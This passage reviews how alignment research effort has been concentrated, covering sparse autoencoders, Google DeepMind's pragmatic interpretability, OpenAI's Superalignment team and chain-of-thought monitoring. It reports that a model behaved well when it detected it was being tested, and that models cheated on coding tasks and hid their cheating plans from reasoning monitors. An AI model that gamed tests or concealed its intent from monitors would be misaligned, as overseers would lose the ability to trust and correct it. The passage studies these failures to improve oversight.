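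Their disagreement affects where the researchers should go next. If the fault is in SAEs, they could move to another interpretability technique, but if Marks is right, that technique may lose to simple methods too. He thinks interpretability has the best chance of beating them on problems where nobody can collect data that separates wanted from unwanted behaviour. His example was stopping a classifier from relying on gender without such data, but deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task. This made him less confident in the method, though not in the general argument.

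### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change, which it called pragmatic interpretability. The team advises researchers to choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then find a task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It also advises them to try the simplest methods first and to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that can confirm what they think they have found.

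Its main example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. They had derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The subtraction might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour. The team thinks this is unlikely but says researchers must check for it.

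The team had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks, but it still described that goal as "one bet among several" and asked only that more incoming researchers choose pragmatic work. It expected curiosity-driven research to attract more people than its value justified, because researchers enjoy it, though it admitted that it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. The claim that the field had over-concentrated was therefore an informed guess, not based on a count of how many researchers worked on each approach.

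Others continued with the ambitious goal. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that future systems will probably look very different from today's, and that researchers who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. He also thinks that the ambitious approach has good measures of progress. Every technique currently scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers can start with looser tests and tighten them. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because they had built their models to be easy to interpret.

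The commenters on Gao's post mostly wanted both pragmatic and ambitious work. One argued that pragmatic methods are limited because a model under pressure to pass a check may learn to hide what the check looks for. The same commenter thought "promising" should mean that work could produce useful results after ten years of effort. Google DeepMind wants results within about ten years and especially values work that produces them in two to five. People may rank the ambitious work differently just because they expect to have different amounts of time.

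*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes a third approach: training AI assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations and explain their predictions to people. One such system passes the activations through a short list of concepts, somewhat as an SAE does, but the list is now kept short so that people can inspect it, whether or not its concepts are the true units of the model's computation. As Duerr and Fischer's account of pursuit allows, part of an idea can remain useful even if the idea disappoints in its original role.

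None of this settles when to accept an explanation that an SAE produces. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) holds that a valid explanation must be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could fail. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects theoretical virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science for choosing between valid explanations. It responds to a case in which two research groups gave contradictory explanations of how the same kind of network performs the same task.

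Several of their explanatory virtues apply to SAEs. They define accuracy as the probability of the data that researchers already had, given the explanation, and fruitfulness as the probability of data they collect later. Testing an SAE on unfamiliar prompts tests its fruitfulness, but many SAE researchers had spent much longer on something closer to accuracy. An explanation is also better if it is hard to vary, meaning any small change makes it fit worse or become more complex. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of its latents match. If quite different lists of concepts fit about equally well, it is hard to defend any one list as a record of real things inside the model.

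Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard these virtues as signs of truth, which makes them mainly standards for acceptance. But they also suggest working on the virtues that they find current methods neglect, which are simplicity, the ability to explain several observations together, and general principles that hold across networks. The neglect alone does not justify this recommendation, because a method that lacks a virtue is worth developing only if it could acquire that virtue with reasonable effort.

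By November 2026 SAEs had become a standard tool with well-known faults. Barez and colleagues say that researchers designed them for exploring a model when nobody yet knows which concepts it uses. For concepts already identified, they recommend linear probes or similar methods, which is close to Google DeepMind's view. The Google DeepMind team also kept working on SAEs. Callum McDougall, one of the March 2025 authors, led the paper on a new public collection of them later in 2025. Barez and colleagues list six broad approaches to interpretability, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones, and say that none is best for every purpose.

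The failure of the larger hope counts against SAEs as a way to make models fully readable, but it hardly shows that researchers were wrong to start working on them. The possible benefit was very large, and nobody could have known whether SAEs would work without building them. The better criticism is that researchers should have compared them with simpler methods sooner. Linear probes were already popular between 2016 and 2019, before SAEs for language models existed. But good SAEs for large models appeared only in 2024, and a fair test on a task like detecting harmful intent would have been difficult before then. The avoidable delay was therefore perhaps a year, though that is a lot of research time when much of a subfield is involved.

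### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power that the company had secured by then.

The money and computing power went to one plan, which was to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use a great deal of computing power to let it do most of the remaining work. For this, the team needed a way to train models on tasks that people cannot judge, and ways to check the trained model for hidden problems. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its checks would catch them.

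OpenAI said that success was not guaranteed, and that the usual training methods depend on human supervision and would not extend to systems much smarter than people. It was optimistic because several ideas had looked good in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. These are reasons to pursue the approach, and the last is testability, which Fleisher also used to defend the early work on ulcers and bacteria.

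The team published its best-known result, on weak-to-strong generalisation, in December 2023. A model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, a far stronger model, and GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This early result was encouraging, but the team was still a long way from building an automated researcher.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. *Fortune* reported, citing several unnamed people, that the team had never received the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

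Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk, because the promise covered only the computing power the company had already secured. Suppose the company had 100 units in 2023 and 1,000 four years later. The team's 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 2%. A commitment that sounds like a lasting concentration of effort can therefore turn out to be small.

The end of the team is very little evidence of whether the plan was right, since nobody carried it out. Leike went on to similar work at Anthropic, whose automated researchers have since done well on narrow, well-measured problems. Doubts about whether such systems can handle harder problems do not depend on what happened at OpenAI.

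The outcome does count against the way OpenAI made the commitment. A plan that needs a fifth of a company's computing power is feasible only if the company keeps providing it, and a single group of executives, who were also competing to sell products, could withdraw that support. Fischer separates the promise of an idea from the promise of the place where people work on it, and here the idea may have been good while the place was not. An outside funder who put researchers into this plan would have needed to ask what OpenAI would owe them if its priorities changed. The failure might also have done less damage if other organisations had been working on the same plan with their own resources.

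### Monitoring what models write as they reason

Many recent models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, more than forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that people or other AI systems could read this reasoning and catch signs of bad intentions before a model acted on them. They asked for more research on the method and for investment in it alongside other safety methods, so this is a weaker case of concentration than the other two. Nobody has measured how much of the field responded.

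Researchers had unusually good reasons, by the standards of alignment, to concentrate on monitoring models' written reasoning. On hard problems, a model has to use that reasoning as a kind of working memory, so some of what it is doing must appear there. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers had shown that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. The method was also easy to use. In its December 2025 account of pragmatic interpretability, Google DeepMind called reading the reasoning "remarkably convenient and powerful" and often tried it before anything more complicated.

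There was also evidence of its limits. When the OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to keep cheating while leaving the plans out of its written reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe how a model may also write a fluent explanation that does not match how it reached its answer, because training rewards text that people find helpful.

Korbak and colleagues therefore called the opportunity fragile. Developers might train models in ways that make their reasoning drift away from readable language, or penalise reasoning that looks bad. They might also build models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Google DeepMind thought detecting deception in such models would be extremely important, but that too little was known about their designs for researchers to study the problem productively yet. In their 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked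 developers to consider how their choices would affect monitoring.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that the opportunity was shrinking and that models were getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as their capabilities rose. Korbak and colleagues had claimed in 2025 that monitoring worked reasonably well on the models of the time but might not last, and both parts of that claim held up. But researchers could now expect to gain less by working on monitoring.

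An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a monitoring method takes a year to develop and is then worth 10 points for each year in which models' reasoning stays readable. Let s be the chance that it stays readable through any given year. The expected value of the method, before costs, is

10 × (s² + s³ + s⁴ + …) = 10s² ÷ (1 − s)

If s is 90%, this comes to 81 points, and if s is 50%, it comes to 5. If the work must gain more than 6 points to justify doing it, it is an excellent project in the first situation and not worth doing in the second, although the method works equally well in both.

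Delay also loses more value when an opportunity is fragile. If the work starts a year late, the value falls by a tenth when s is 90% and by half when s is 50%. A funder who thinks an opportunity is short-lived should therefore either put people on it quickly or leave it alone. Building up gradually is a sensible way to test most ideas, but here it would waste much of the value.

She might do better to fund research on training methods that keep reasoning readable. If researchers found such methods and these raised s from 50% to 70%, the value of the monitoring method would rise from 5 points to about 16. In practice, this depends on a few developers, who may have to give up some performance to use the methods, and outside researchers can do little if the developers refuse.

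Evidence that a method works today is not enough to justify a lasting concentration on it. Monitoring models' written reasoning had better evidence behind it in 2025 than SAEs had in 2023 or than Superalignment's plan ever had, yet its promise began to fade within about a year. Anyone who had moved 90 researchers to it would have needed to decide beforehand what would justify moving them again. One possible signal is the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that monitors catch in each new model. If that share fell, there would be reason to move researchers to other kinds of oversight, and developers who rely on monitoring would have an even more urgent reason to stop depending on it alone.
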